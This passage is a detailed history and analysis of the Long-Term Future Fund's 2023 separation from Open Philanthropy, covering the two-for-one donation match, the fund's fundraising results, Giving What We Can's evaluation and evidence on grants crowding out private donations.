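Daniel stepped down as chair of the EAIF on the day of the announcement, and Bergal planned to step down as chair of the LTFF in October. Parikh thought EA Funds was unlikely to let another Open Philanthropy employee chair a fund, but added in a footnote that this was not a strong commitment. He would meet with a different trustee of Effective Ventures instead of Claire Zabel, the chairs' supervisor, but he announced no change to Zabel's seat on its board. For the next six months, the donation match would replace the fixed grants.

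Jeroen Willems, a reader who welcomed the plan, thought it really important that nobody work for both organisations. Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the LTFF, replied under calebp's announcement that the plan did not require this. The new policy covered only chairs, so Open Philanthropy employees could still serve as ordinary fund managers, though Eth presumed they would be a minority. The chair was the most important post to separate because the chair reviewed most applications. But an Open Philanthropy employee could still be the only person to read an application in full.

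Bergal published *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023) four minutes after Parikh's announcement. She wrote mainly about the strain of running a fund that had grown so quickly, and described her job as "half-heartedly managing a small team". At the fund's public Q&A a month later, Zhang attributed some of its past problems to Bergal's uncertainty about whether her LTFF work was more valuable than her day job at Open Philanthropy. Her two roles therefore caused a practical problem, because they competed for her time, and may also have affected the fund's judgement.

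### The six aims

Parikh listed six things the separation could help achieve. He did not say how to measure them, so donors who wanted to check progress would have had to devise their own tests.

He began with the diversity of perspectives among funders. The clearest success would be for the LTFF to fund a good project that Open Philanthropy had considered and rejected. Such cases were probably rare. Bergal estimated in September that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. A grant to one of the other 90% might reflect a different view of what was worth funding, or might only mean that the applicant had not applied to Open Philanthropy.

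One commenter asked Parikh how he would make sure that perspectives became more diverse. Parikh replied that he didn't think EA Funds had explicit plans for this. He said the funds would look for the grants that seemed most cost-effective to them, which would sometimes lead to different decisions from Open Philanthropy's, but they would not deliberately choose against its views. He would consider the mix of worldviews when hiring, but he mostly wanted people with strong grantmaking skills and good reasoning.

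The commenter objected that it was then "a little (unintentionally) misleading" to put diversity at the top of the list. Parikh accepted the criticism and deleted the opening line of his answer, which had said that EA Funds was not explicitly trying to increase diversity. He explained that he had probably misread the question. He kept the sentence about having no explicit plans and promised a fuller answer later.

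The objection was a good one, but the separation could still have improved the LTFF's decisions without changing its outlook. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, an appeal to donors at the end of August, Linch and calebp (2023) expected no "substantive world view shifts" from the change, but they did expect the funds to become a bit less likely to share Open Philanthropy's errors. Two funders with similar beliefs can catch some of each other's mistakes if they read applications separately. A sign of this would be LTFF grants that Open Philanthropy later wished it had made.

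Parikh also wanted small and medium-sized projects to rely less on a single funder. The fixed grants had worked against this. Zhang recalled that Open Philanthropy had not wanted to support an organisation directly and then fund it again through the LTFF, so the LTFF had cut back on evaluating organisations that Open Philanthropy already funded. These organisations had the most to lose if Open Philanthropy stopped funding them. To keep one of them going after such a loss, the LTFF would need a lot of money from other donors, and during the match two of every three matched dollars would still come from Open Philanthropy.

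It would be harder to tell whether people had become more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, because nobody can count the criticisms people keep to themselves. One encouraging sign would be grantees criticising Open Philanthropy in public and then winning money from the LTFF. But applicants could also be nervous about criticising the LTFF. JJ Hepburn commented that his experience with EA Funds was a significant part of his decision to shut down his organisation, AI Safety Support, and that he "might find the courage" to say more publicly at some point. Parikh apologised for Hepburn's negative experience and invited him to send feedback.

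The fourth aim was for EA Funds to feel less beholden to Open Philanthropy. Parikh had spoken to several fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he thought necessary, and the Open Philanthropy employee who evaluated EA Funds also thought this was unnecessary.

Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, gave a practical reason for this in a comment on abergal's post. Managers had very little time, and evaluating a new organisation with a large budget took a lot of it, so they were more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's assessment. Zhang said Open Philanthropy's evaluations did not play a large part in his own. But he spent less time checking a project for reputational risks if Open Philanthropy had already funded it, and in technical fields such as biosecurity he might ask Open Philanthropy for a quick explanation of its decision. He expected to reduce this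 influence.

The LTFF had also deliberately adopted Open Philanthropy's standards. Zhang said that in 2021 and 2022 it tried to some degree to share a funding bar with other funders in the field, which in practice meant copying Open Philanthropy's. He expected the two bars to be similar again by about October 2023 if fundraising went well. The LTFF could still be independent with a similar bar as long as its managers estimated each project's value themselves. A good test would be whether they approved grants after hearing Open Philanthropy's doubts. If Kagan was right about the cause, though, managers would keep borrowing Open Philanthropy's opinions until they had more time to form their own.

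Parikh also hoped that EA Funds could pursue activities that it found highly promising and Open Philanthropy did not. It would have achieved this if other donors paid for a new programme that Open Philanthropy had declined to support. The first new programme EA Funds wanted, which would seek out projects in information security, would not have counted because Linch and calebp expected Open Philanthropy to fund it initially. Open Philanthropy had also made the match conditional on signs that the funds were operating much as before, which gave EA Funds a reason to put off its more unusual ideas for at least six months.

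Finally, the separation was meant to reduce the risk that either organisation's actions would harm the other. Linch and calebp added that Open Philanthropy wanted fewer entanglements partly to protect its reputation. If the separation worked, critics of an LTFF grant that attracted bad publicity would blame only the LTFF. The LTFF might then find it easier to consider such grants, which Habryka named as one of the two kinds he most often disagreed with others about. But Open Philanthropy could achieve this aim even if the LTFF went on choosing exactly the projects that Open Philanthropy would have chosen, in which case donors would not gain a fund that judged differently.

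### The costs Parikh expected

calebp listed three drawbacks. EA Funds would have to spend a much larger proportion of its time raising money. Parikh estimated in the comments that it spent about 100 times as long evaluating and comparing grants as it did on fundraising, and he already thought it should spend more on fundraising.

He also thought that both funds would probably be well short of money and have to reject promising applications, including some that met other funders' standards. They might refer these applicants elsewhere, but Open Philanthropy would not necessarily consider them. Parikh said in September that having a chair who worked at Open Philanthropy had helped less than people might think, because Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating every application that the LTFF liked but could not afford. EA Funds was working on a way to share applications without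 obliging Open Philanthropy to consider them.

The third drawback was that the two chairs would be hard to replace. Few people had grantmaking experience, and the best candidates usually had other valuable work. EA Funds also had too few experienced grantmakers to manage new recruits, and some candidates might worry that a job so closely tied to effective altruism would limit their careers. Bergal still had two months to serve, but Daniel had already left, and Parikh was filling in for him at the EAIF. One reader asked why the chairs were leaving before EA Funds had found successors. Habryka agreed that this seemed "kind of bad", though he said he didn't know the details.

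EA Funds agreed to give up its guaranteed grants before it knew who would pay the staff needed to replace that money. When Zach Stein-Perlman asked who would now cover its operating costs in Open Philanthropy's place, Parikh wasn't sure, but suggested raising the money separately, charging the individual funds or asking a few private donors.

### Zabel's explanation and a less friendly one

Zabel explained Open Philanthropy's reasons in a section of the announcement. She wanted the funds to depend less on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them while they looked for other supporters. Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money the LTFF should get under the fixed grants. The match would instead rely on people outside Open Philanthropy to assess the fund, and Open Philanthropy's money would increase the effect of their judgement.

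Zabel therefore warned readers that the match was not necessarily "a strong endorsement of the Funds, especially going forwards". Open Philanthropy had based its offer on past experience. The funds seemed to have reasonable processes, and they had supported projects that Open Philanthropy often thought valuable but had not come across itself. She was trying to balance the chance that other grantmakers might notice what Open Philanthropy missed against its wish to conserve money for the projects it thought best. The money for the match would otherwise probably have gone to Open Philanthropy's other grantmaking on long-term risks.

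One difficulty with relying on outside donors was that most of them knew less about the LTFF than Open Philanthropy did. Bergal thought the wider community had "fairly little insight into the fund's current operations". Some of the people whose judgement Zabel wanted to amplify would have been judging the fund mainly by its reputation. Open Philanthropy also kept some control, because it set the matching rate, the cap and the conditions.

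At the end of August, a commenter named MichaelStJules suggested that Open Philanthropy's offer of a match might be a final grant to something it was leaving. He was replying, under the appeal by Linch and calebp, to Parikh's argument that the offer and Open Philanthropy's past grants were some evidence that it thought the money would do more good at EA Funds than elsewhere. Open Philanthropy had made a final grant to its criminal justice reform work, he wrote, after concluding that the work no longer met its bar. He added that it had since raised its bar for work on the long-term future, and that the LTFF and the EAIF might no longer meet it. Even if they did, he wrote, Open Philanthropy might prefer to choose the grants itself, and it would regain some of Bergal's and Daniel's time.

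*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky 2023) explains how Open Philanthropy set its new, higher bar for grants. Its staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made on long-term risks in the previous 18 months and worked out which they would still make. About 40% of the money had gone to grants that would clearly qualify, and another 30% to grants that would qualify only under certain conditions, such as needing little staff time to investigate. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable estimate of the overall share that would qualify. In March he added that he expected more grantees than usual to lose their funding, and that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give them time to plan. A six-month match with no promise of renewal fits that description well, as does Open Philanthropy's decision to propose the change itself, since it had the most to gain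 from an orderly exit.

The dates are evidence against the simplest version of this theory. The new bar took effect around the end of December 2022, and Open Philanthropy made new awards to the two funds in February and May 2023, so it must still have thought they were worth supporting, unless it was already phasing out its support. The LTFF was also a good candidate for the conditional category, because a single grant for regranting would have taken Open Philanthropy much less time than hundreds of small ones. Karnofsky expected total spending on long-term risks to stay level or rise, so Open Philanthropy had not run out of money for the field.

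Open Philanthropy probably did not have the capacity to do the LTFF's work itself, although MichaelStJules supposed that it did. Bergal said that many of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were "extremely capacity-constrained". Only one grantmaker there worked full-time on technical AI safety, the subject of most of the LTFF grants that Habryka found most exciting. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy would need more staff to take on the LTFF's applications. Fund managers generally worked only 3 to 10 hours a week for the LTFF, so Open Philanthropy could not have gained much by getting its employees' time back.

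Zhang thought the LTFF's weakest grants in mid-2023 were better than Open Philanthropy's, because the shortage of money had pushed the LTFF's bar so high. He was moderately confident that a typical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy would agree. He acknowledged that no other institution had yet offered to cover the LTFF's shortfall, which he considered weak evidence against his view.

Both chairs stepped down, and Zabel stopped advising Parikh. If Open Philanthropy had only thought less of the LTFF's grants, it could have stopped paying for them and let its employees keep volunteering there. The departures make more sense if Open Philanthropy worried that people would hold it responsible for the funds' decisions, or if it sincerely wanted the funds to make those decisions without it.

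The friendly and unfriendly explanations could both be partly right. Zabel's remark about saving money for the best projects was close to what MichaelStJules suspected. Most likely, Open Philanthropy still found the funds useful but no longer wanted to guarantee their budgets or be so closely associated with their choices. It contributed to EA Funds' operating costs again in January 2025, so it did not withdraw entirely.

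### Other reactions

Several readers liked the idea of the field depending less on one funder. Nathan Young did not know whether it would work but thanked Parikh for "taking a big risk". A reader called porby, who did AI safety work part-time and was thinking of earning money to donate, was alarmed that the budget was smaller than what porby would earn in a significant number of plausible futures.

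The long-time donor who had called the two funds a "slush fund" hoped that the separation would change that impression and lead to better grants. Someone from the LTFF replied that few of the grants in the fund's recent report required donors to be philosophically committed to the long-term future, but that many were probably worthwhile only if AI or a pandemic had a real chance of causing a catastrophe in the next 20 to 100 years.

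The donor, who had some experience with airborne diseases, was not satisfied. The donor wrote that funders in effective altruism tended to pick people who shared their values over the leading experts, and so ended up paying friends or friends of friends. The LTFF's representative found this too general to act on and asked for examples of bad grants or wrongly rejected applications. The donor did not want to dispute specific LTFF grants in public but offered to talk privately. The donor did publicly criticise the EAIF's payments to student organisers, and Parikh replied that the EAIF no longer supported university groups.

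The donor gave no evidence that the LTFF had favoured anyone's friends, but Kagan had described a milder form of this problem from the inside. She wrote that managers relied heavily on personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. This made it easy for the LTFF to fund effective altruists and members of the related rationalist community, but much less likely to spot promising people its managers didn't already know. Kagan had left because of other duties after FTX collapsed, and had stayed away partly because she was sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with so little supervision. She was excited about more independence from Open Philanthropy, but also wanted the LTFF to recruit more widely and to hire managers with more time, even if they had less expertise.

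## August 2023 to January 2024: the two-for-one match and the appeal to donors

Open Philanthropy's two-for-one match ran for six months from 2 August 2023. The LTFF and the EAIF could each receive up to $3.5 million, and each had to raise $1.75 million from other donors to get the full amount.

Open Philanthropy would not match gifts from any funder that gave the two funds more than $5 million a year in total, or that seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruism and work on long-term risks. Claire Zabel explained that matching these gifts could make the funds more dependent on existing major donors, which was the opposite of what Open Philanthropy wanted. The $20 million limit may have ruled out Jaan Tallinn. If his awards had been eligible and had stayed at their 2021 level of about $2.1 million, they alone could have been enough to secure the LTFF's entire match.

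Parikh expected the funds to meet the condition that they keep operating much as before, and promised to warn donors if that changed. After the six months, Open Philanthropy might offer another match, plausibly at a lower rate because the funds would have had more time to find supporters.

### What a matched dollar added

Fund manager Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch, told donors that the match made their gifts less fungible. If Open Philanthropy had topped the LTFF up to a fixed target under the old arrangement, another donor's $1,000 would only have freed $1,000 of Open Philanthropy's money for other grants.

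That is the extreme case. Open Philanthropy set its grants in advance, so it could respond to extra donations only by making the next grant smaller. No public document shows whether it did.

Under the match, the same $1,000 gift would bring the LTFF $3,000. Of this, $2,000 would come from Open Philanthropy, which would probably have spent it on other grants for long-term risks. The benefit of the match therefore depends on how good those other grants are. Let v be the value of a dollar in Open Philanthropy's other grants, where a dollar at the LTFF has a value of 1. A $1 gift adds 3 at the LTFF and removes 2v elsewhere, so its total value is

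3 − 2v = 1 + 2(1 − v).

| Value of an Open Philanthropy dollar (v) | $1 gift when Open Philanthropy tops up the fund | $1 gift under the match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

MichaelStJules, the commenter who suspected that the match was a final grant, worked out the results for 0.9 and 0.1. At 0.9, donors who thought the LTFF only slightly better than Open Philanthropy got a 20% bonus, although the offer looked like a tripling of their money. Those who thought the two equally good got no bonus. Anyone who thought Open Philanthropy's grants were more than one and a half times as good as the LTFF's would, by their own estimate, have done harm by giving, because each dollar they gave would have moved $2 away from better projects.

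Zhang made the same point on Manifund, a website where people fund projects directly, after a donor there called the match too good a deal to miss. He was reasonably confident that Open Philanthropy would not give the LTFF the money unless the public gave first. But he warned that the altruistic value of the match could be "much less than 3x", because the money came from Open Philanthropy's budget for long-term risks rather than from Dustin Moskovitz's personal spending or an unrelated charity.

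The LTFF's opinion of its grants implies a fairly small bonus from the match. The end-of-August appeal estimated that past grants from the LTFF and the EAIF had been about as good as Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety and community building, which would put v close to 1. But Zhang thought the LTFF's weakest grants had become better than Open Philanthropy's by mid-2023, when money was short. If they were 25% better, v was 0.8 and a matched dollar was worth 1.4 unmatched dollars.

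The formula also assumes that the match would not have filled without the donor's gift. If other people were going to give the full $1.75 million anyway, Open Philanthropy would pay the same $3.5 million, and an extra $1 gift would add only $1. If the chance of this is p, the value of a $1 gift falls to 1 + 2(1 − p)(1 − v). A donor who put v at 0.5 and thought the match had a 75% chance of filling anyway would value a $1 gift at 1.25, compared with 2.0 if the match were certain to fall short. Since the LTFF's match filled with more than a month to spare, most of its donors probably affected when Open Philanthropy paid more than how much it paid.

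Someone from the LTFF had a different reservation about these calculations. If Alice and Bob each think their own dollars do ten times as much good as the other's, each can feel clever for drawing money out of the other's budget. But if they know each other well and cooperate on other things, they should be able to find a better arrangement. Open Philanthropy had designed the match, so donors who claimed its money weren't tricking it, but they were still deciding how to split a shared pool between two groups of grantmakers who wanted much the same things.

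### How much the LTFF asked for

The fund was close to running out of money when the match began. According to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), the LTFF had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July and had been spending about $1 million a month that spring. It ideally wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year.

Parikh's announcement in August covered the next six months. He thought the fund could spend $1 million a month on projects above its bar, or $6 million in total, and expected the public to give $720,000. The match would raise that to $2.16 million, leaving a gap of $3.84 million. Since each new dollar would bring two more, Parikh asked for about a third of the gap, another $1.27 million.

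Parikh's calculation ignored the cap on the match, which the same post described. Donations of $720,000 plus $1.27 million would have required almost $4 million from Open Philanthropy, which had promised at most $3.5 million. Other donors therefore had to supply $2.5 million of the $6 million. Subtracting the $720,000 leaves $1.78 million still to raise, about $500,000 more than Parikh asked for. His figure for the EAIF was unaffected by the cap, because the donations he wanted for it would have used only about $3.2 million of the match.

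Linch and Parikh corrected the calculation in the end-of-August appeal. They also added $200,000 to the LTFF's budget as its "fair share" of EA Funds' operating costs, which Linch expected to rise to about $800,000 a year. EA Funds was considering paying these costs out of public donations, which would leave about 94% to 97% of each gift for grantees.

| LTFF, six months | Parikh's announcement | The same, with the cap applied | End-of-August appeal |
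|---|---|---|---|
| Spending target | $6.0 million | $6.0 million | $6.2 million |
| Donations already expected | $0.72 million | $0.72 million | $0.7 million |
| Additional donations sought | $1.27 million | $1.78 million | $2.0 million |
| Needed from Open Philanthropy | $4.0 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

The first $1.05 million of the $2 million in additional donations would bring in the remaining $2.1 million of the match, and the other $950,000 would be unmatched. A donor who gave after the match reached its cap would add $1 to the fund for each dollar given. That donor would have less effect than an earlier one if v was below 1 and the match would otherwise have gone unfilled.

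### Two-thirds of the matched money

Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 according to the appeal, or about 45% according to EA Funds. Under a two-for-one match, it would supply 67% of the matched money. Even if the LTFF reached its $6.2 million target, Open Philanthropy's share would be 56%. To bring that share back to 40%, other donors would have had to give $5.25 million, three times what the match required.

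Open Philanthropy's monthly contribution could also rise. Its contribution for 2022 is best estimated at $4.8 million, or $400,000 a month. A full match would pay $583,000 a month for half a year. But over a full year with no further grant, the $3.5 million total would be more than a quarter below the 2022 estimate.

A smaller match would have fitted the goal of independence better. Under the two-for-one match, Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of the combined donations and matching funds. Jeroen Willems, one of the readers who welcomed the separation, thought even 50 cents for each dollar would be great once the six months were over. That rate would have reduced Open Philanthropy's share to a third. But at the donation levels Parikh expected, it would have brought the LTFF only $60,000 a month from Open Philanthropy, at a time when the fund had one month's spending in the bank.

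The match gave small donors much more power over the fund's size, although Open Philanthropy still provided most of the money. Under the fixed grants, the LTFF would have kept Open Philanthropy's money even if its other donors lost interest. Under the match, the fund would lose $3 every time somebody decided not to give $1, until the match reached its limit.

### The case for giving at once

In the appeal, Oliver Habryka said the LTFF's next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Donors would have to give about $430,000 of that. Many of these opportunities came from participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers, who wanted to continue research they had begun there and could not wait long for an answer. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just read a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third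 and a half of them, far more than the fund was on track to support.

Habryka also told donors that he had not been raising money for the LTFF publicly because he had reservations about it and was unsure about its future. He was "honestly unsure" about the value of giving it more than about $2 million. The appeal itself warned that donors would concentrate their money in a single grantmaker, and that small grants might encourage talented people to live from grant to grant instead of working in technology, policy or universities.

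In the comments, Parikh guessed that $100 given immediately would be as useful to the funds as $140 given in three months, or about $350 given in six months, after the match ended. Most of the $350 came from the match, which would turn $100 given at once into $300. Compared with that $300, the $350 implies a penalty of only about 17% for waiting six months. This is oddly smaller than his 40% penalty for waiting three months, although he may have expected money to be easier to find by then. Parikh stressed that these were mostly gut impressions. He was estimating usefulness to the funds, so he subtracted nothing for what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with its share.

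One reader doubted that an applicant would prefer $10,000 now to $14,000 in three months. If the fund expected large donors later in the year, the reader suggested, it could pay half of each stipend now and the rest when they gave, so that fourteen researchers could start work instead of ten. People from the LTFF replied that living on a 12-month grant was already precarious. On three-month grants, they said, many researchers would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and some would leave for universities or companies. They added that the fund could not plan around money that a donor was only privately considering giving, though it might be able to borrow against a firm written promise.

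Someone on the LTFF's side of this exchange said that if income of $100,000 a month or less became normal, the fund would need to seriously consider shrinking or closing. They did not consider this very likely. Yet Parikh was forecasting only $120,000 a month from the public, and the fund needed money to find a successor to Asya Bergal as chair. A strong candidate would want some assurance that the fund would have enough to give away, and usually a guaranteed salary. Without a strong chair, the fund would find it harder to persuade donors to give.

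### What donors gave

On 13 September, six weeks into the match, Linch (2023) reported that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, counting only money in the bank and extremely credible promises. This was already more than the $700,000 Parikh had expected for the whole six months. With the match, the fund had $3.3 million to spend, or about $550,000 a month. It could pay for every project on a published list of what it would fund with $1 million, and for about half of the further projects it would fund with $5 million.

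Linch no longer considered either fund badly short of money for the next six months, though the LTFF still had little more than half of its target of $1 million a month. He thought some regular donors had probably given earlier than planned because of the appeal.

The LTFF took until about 21 December to raise the remaining $650,000 it needed to claim the whole match. Weekly giving had fallen by about three-quarters since the first six weeks but was still well above Parikh's original forecast. The online dashboard showed $3.34 million of the $3.5 million claimed, and gifts not yet shown there were enough to cover the rest. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *May 2023 to March 2024*, a report on the LTFF's grants, that donors had filled the match.

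The EAIF did much worse. It had raised about $500,000 by mid-September, and by 21 December it had claimed only $1.3 million of its match, corresponding to $650,000 in donations. Zhang expected it to still be below the cap when the offer expired at the end of January. He suggested that donors who liked the two funds about equally, and preferred both to Open Philanthropy's least valuable grants, should now give to the EAIF. The formula supports this advice, because with v at 0.5, a dollar for the EAIF was worth 2.0 and a dollar for the LTFF, which had no match left to claim, was worth 1.0.

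Small gifts may not have supplied most of the money. Manifund lists six donations to the LTFF, totalling $116,000, before the fund's first withdrawal there, and one of them was for $100,000. Some of EA Funds' largest donors also gave through private arrangements that did not appear on the dashboard. A comment under *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* acknowledged that EA Funds had no public dashboard covering all its donations, so outsiders cannot check its totals.

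The match did not get the LTFF to its spending target. Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants from May 2023 to March 2024, or about $490,000 a month. It approved 19% of applications, down from 30% in the year to March 2023. Its funding bar peaked around September 2023, then fell back to about its early 2023 level as the new money arrived. The EAIF paid out $1.39 million over nine and a half months, against a target of $800,000 a month (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *March 2024*, 2024).

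### The $5.03 million grant

In December 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded EA Funds two grants totalling $5,026,513. These were almost certainly its payment for the match, though neither Good Ventures' description of the award nor Open Philanthropy's own mentions a match.

The amount is close to what Open Philanthropy owed by 21 December, which was $3.5 million for the LTFF and $1.3 million for the EAIF, or $4.8 million in total. The remaining $227,000 could be matching for a further $113,000 in donations to the EAIF, about what Parikh had expected that fund to receive in December and January. It could equally be a contribution to operating costs, which the descriptions mention. Open Philanthropy's earlier joint awards were all in whole thousands of dollars, so a total ending in $513 looks more like a calculated figure.

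Also, no other award could have paid for the match, since Open Philanthropy's next listed grant to EA Funds was the $602,000 for operating costs in January 2025. Zhang later told Manifund's donors that the LTFF had disbursed the match money to projects, so it did arrive. The main difficulty is the award's December date, because donors could still claim matching until the end of January. Open Philanthropy may have estimated the final amount, or entered the award under the month in which it approved the payment.

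If this is right, a total of Open Philanthropy's support should not include both the $5.03 million and the match. The LTFF's part of the award was probably $3.5 million, or slightly more if it included some operating costs.

### An outside evaluation

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends places to give, made the most systematic outside assessment of the LTFF during the match. It published its findings in November 2023 and recommended the LTFF as one of its top-rated funds. It also made the LTFF responsible for half the budget of its new Risks and Resilience Fund.

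Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) describes how the researchers evaluated grantmakers. They asked each grantmaker for information, chose the questions most likely to decide their recommendation, and showed these to the grantmaker for comment. They then investigated until they felt able to justify a decision. They spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning and correspondence.

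They found that the LTFF attracted high-quality applicants, had a good basic process for choosing among them and could use a lot more money. They wanted it to keep fuller and better records of why it made grants, and to answer applicants faster. They attributed both weaknesses mainly to the fund's difficulty in finding enough grantmaking capacity to keep up with applications.

The other half of the budget went to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors. Michael Townsend, who wrote both evaluations, could find no justifiable reason to give an extra dollar to one fund over the other. In *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) explained that he thought Longview's processes had less room for improvement than the LTFF's, but he did not conclude that its grants were better. Longview made fewer, larger grants and could spend more time on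 each. Gifts to the LTFF were more likely to pay for projects that would otherwise go unfunded, while gifts to Longview's fund were more likely to displace money from Open Philanthropy or from Longview's own wealthy clients.

That last comparison supports the LTFF's claim to be useful as a second funder, but the evidence behind the recommendation was thin. Townsend acknowledged that the researchers had no deep expertise in catastrophic risks and had consulted outside reviewers only late in the process. Giving What We Can was a project of Effective Ventures, which also hosted the LTFF. The standard of "no clearly better alternative" was easy to meet because Giving What We Can had compared only two funds in this area and had not yet looked at a third, run by Founders Pledge. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund did not take donations from the general public.

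A reader named Huw later complained that Giving What We Can presented the LTFF alongside GiveWell, whose charity evaluations rest on much stronger evidence, and so made the LTFF seem comparably well vetted. Townsend, who had left Giving What We Can by then, replied that the organization tried to help donors do the most good according to their own worldview, and that someone very worried about AI might still prefer the LTFF even if GiveWell evaluated its grants better. Huw thought a short label explaining the difference in evidence would help, but Townsend worried that warning labels could also make people too negative.

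Donors still had to estimate v for themselves. The value of the match depended on how the LTFF compared with Open Philanthropy, but Giving What We Can had compared the LTFF only with the other funds donors could give to.

### Did the fixed grants discourage fundraising?

Parikh estimated that EA Funds spent 100 times as long on grants as on fundraising. The LTFF's managers together did the work of about 1.5 full-time staff, or roughly 3,000 hours a year, so at that ratio fundraising would have taken about 30 hours a year. Parikh said he had spent relatively little time on relationships with donors because he put finding good applications and improving grantmaking first.

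Economists have found the same preference in other charities. When a charity receives a large grant, private donations often fall, an effect called crowding out. Donors might give less because they think the charity no longer needs them, or the charity might stop asking. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, separated the two explanations using the tax returns of 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002. Most of the charities provided social services such as housing, food and job training, and the grants came from government. A natural disaster can raise both grants and donations, which would hide any crowding out, so the study used statistical methods meant to isolate the effect of the grant.

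A $1,000 grant reduced a charity's private donations by $727. Donors responded to the grant itself by giving $45 more, but the charity cut its fundraising spending by $137 and lost $772 in donations as a result, more than $5 for each dollar it saved. After counting the savings, the charity was only $410 better off. When Andreoni and Payne changed which kinds of charities they included, reduced fundraising still accounted for at least 70% of the lost donations.

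They suggested that funders could limit the damage by making part of a grant conditional on the charity raising new private donations. Open Philanthropy's match worked this way. If the LTFF stopped asking for donations, it would lose Open Philanthropy's money as well.

Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, found a different result in Britain. They followed charities behind 5,071 applications for National Lottery grants, decided between 2002 and early 2006, and compared the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants. They also analysed borderline applications, where luck probably had more influence. The grants did not displace the charities' other income. Medium-sized charities may even have attracted more money from elsewhere, and the benefit lasted beyond the grant period.

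The LTFF was probably more like the American charities. Andreoni and colleagues found the clearest benefits among charities with incomes below £1 million, and the most crowding out among those above £5 million. The LTFF's payout in 2022 would put it in the group above £5 million. Lottery grants also usually paid for distinct new projects, which might give other donors something to build on. Open Philanthropy was paying for more of what the LTFF already did. But neither study covered funds that pass money on to other people, or grants from a private foundation.

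The fund's history gives mixed evidence of crowding out. At the American rate, $4.8 million from Open Philanthropy would have reduced other gifts to the LTFF by about $3.5 million in 2022, but the fund's money from other sources had grown roughly fivefold since 2020. The boom in cryptocurrency and technology shares may have made both Open Philanthropy and other donors more generous, as a natural disaster would, and so hidden some crowding out.

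The response to the appeal fits the American findings better. By December the LTFF had raised two and a half times Parikh's six-month forecast, so many donors were evidently willing to give once it asked. They may also have been reacting to the match, or to the news that good projects were going without money. The EAIF's results suggest that neglected fundraising was not the whole explanation. The EAIF had relied on Open Philanthropy for 84% of its funding, so it should have had the most to gain from asking, yet with the same offer it beat its forecast by only about 60%.

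EA Funds put more work into fundraising after the fixed grants ended. By the end of August, Zhang was spending more than half his working hours at EA Funds, mostly helping Parikh with communications and strategy, and EA Funds was paying his employer, Rethink Priorities, for his time. The LTFF's managers published much more than in earlier years, including detailed lists of the kinds of projects they would fund at different budgets and the kinds they would narrowly reject. By the time he and his colleagues reported on the period, Zhang had joined EA Funds full-time to work mainly on the LTFF. He wanted to find institutions and larger individual donors who would give the fund a steadier income.

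## 2024 and 2025: raising money without a guaranteed grant

After paying its share of the match, Open Philanthropy stopped funding the LTFF's grants. The fund had wanted to spend $1 million a month, and it now had to find all of that money elsewhere.

Even with the match, the fund had spent only about half that much. Zhang and colleagues reported that the managers recommended $6.29 million of grants in the eleven months to March 2024. They approved 159 applications, and the fund had paid 141 of them. The other recipients were presumably still waiting for paperwork or had changed their plans. The match and the gifts that triggered it brought in $5.25 million, or $477,000 a month when spread over the same eleven months, so the fund was spending money about as fast as it raised it.

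| Period | Measure | Total | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Paid out | $12 million | $1 million |
| August 2023 to January 2024 | Target for grants | $6 million | $1 million |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | Recommended | $6.29 million | $572,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | Paid out | $5.36 million | $488,000 |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | Paid out | Apparently never published | Unknown |

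The LTFF appears to have last published a total for its grants in its report covering the period to March 2024. There also seems to be no public figure for donations to the fund in 2024 or 2025. EA Funds warned on its online dashboard that the payout data for 2024 might be incomplete, and the dashboard left out some of the largest gifts, which donors made through other channels.

The *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) of Effective Ventures, the LTFF's host, shows £4.3 million of income for EA Funds' grantmaking in the year to June 2024, down from £12.3 million the year before, while spending fell from £17.5 million to £4.6 million. These figures cover all four funds but only the British charity. The LTFF alone paid out roughly £4.3 million over a similar period, so the American affiliate must have handled much of the money, and some of the apparent fall could be a shift from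 one charity to the other. But the British charity also made grants to only 241 individuals, down from 705, and the LTFF specialised in such grants.

The accounts also show a few small sums going to the LTFF. Giving What We Can's pooled funds, one of which relied on the LTFF for half its budget, transferred £79,979 to be shared between the LTFF and the Animal Welfare Fund. The Centre for the Governance of AI returned £166,235 of an old LTFF grant, money it had not spent on an employee's salary.

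When its managers announced its closure in August 2026, the LTFF still had about $3.7 million to distribute, according to *Closing the LTFF*, enough for more than seven months of grants at the 2023–24 rate. Some of that money may have been saved before 2024, and some may have arrived in 2026. Either way, the LTFF probably stayed small in its last two years more because it had too few people to make grants and look for donors than because it ran out of money. The EAIF was in a similar position in spring 2024, when it held about $2.3 million, much more than it had paid out over the previous nine and a half months.

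### Looking for new donors

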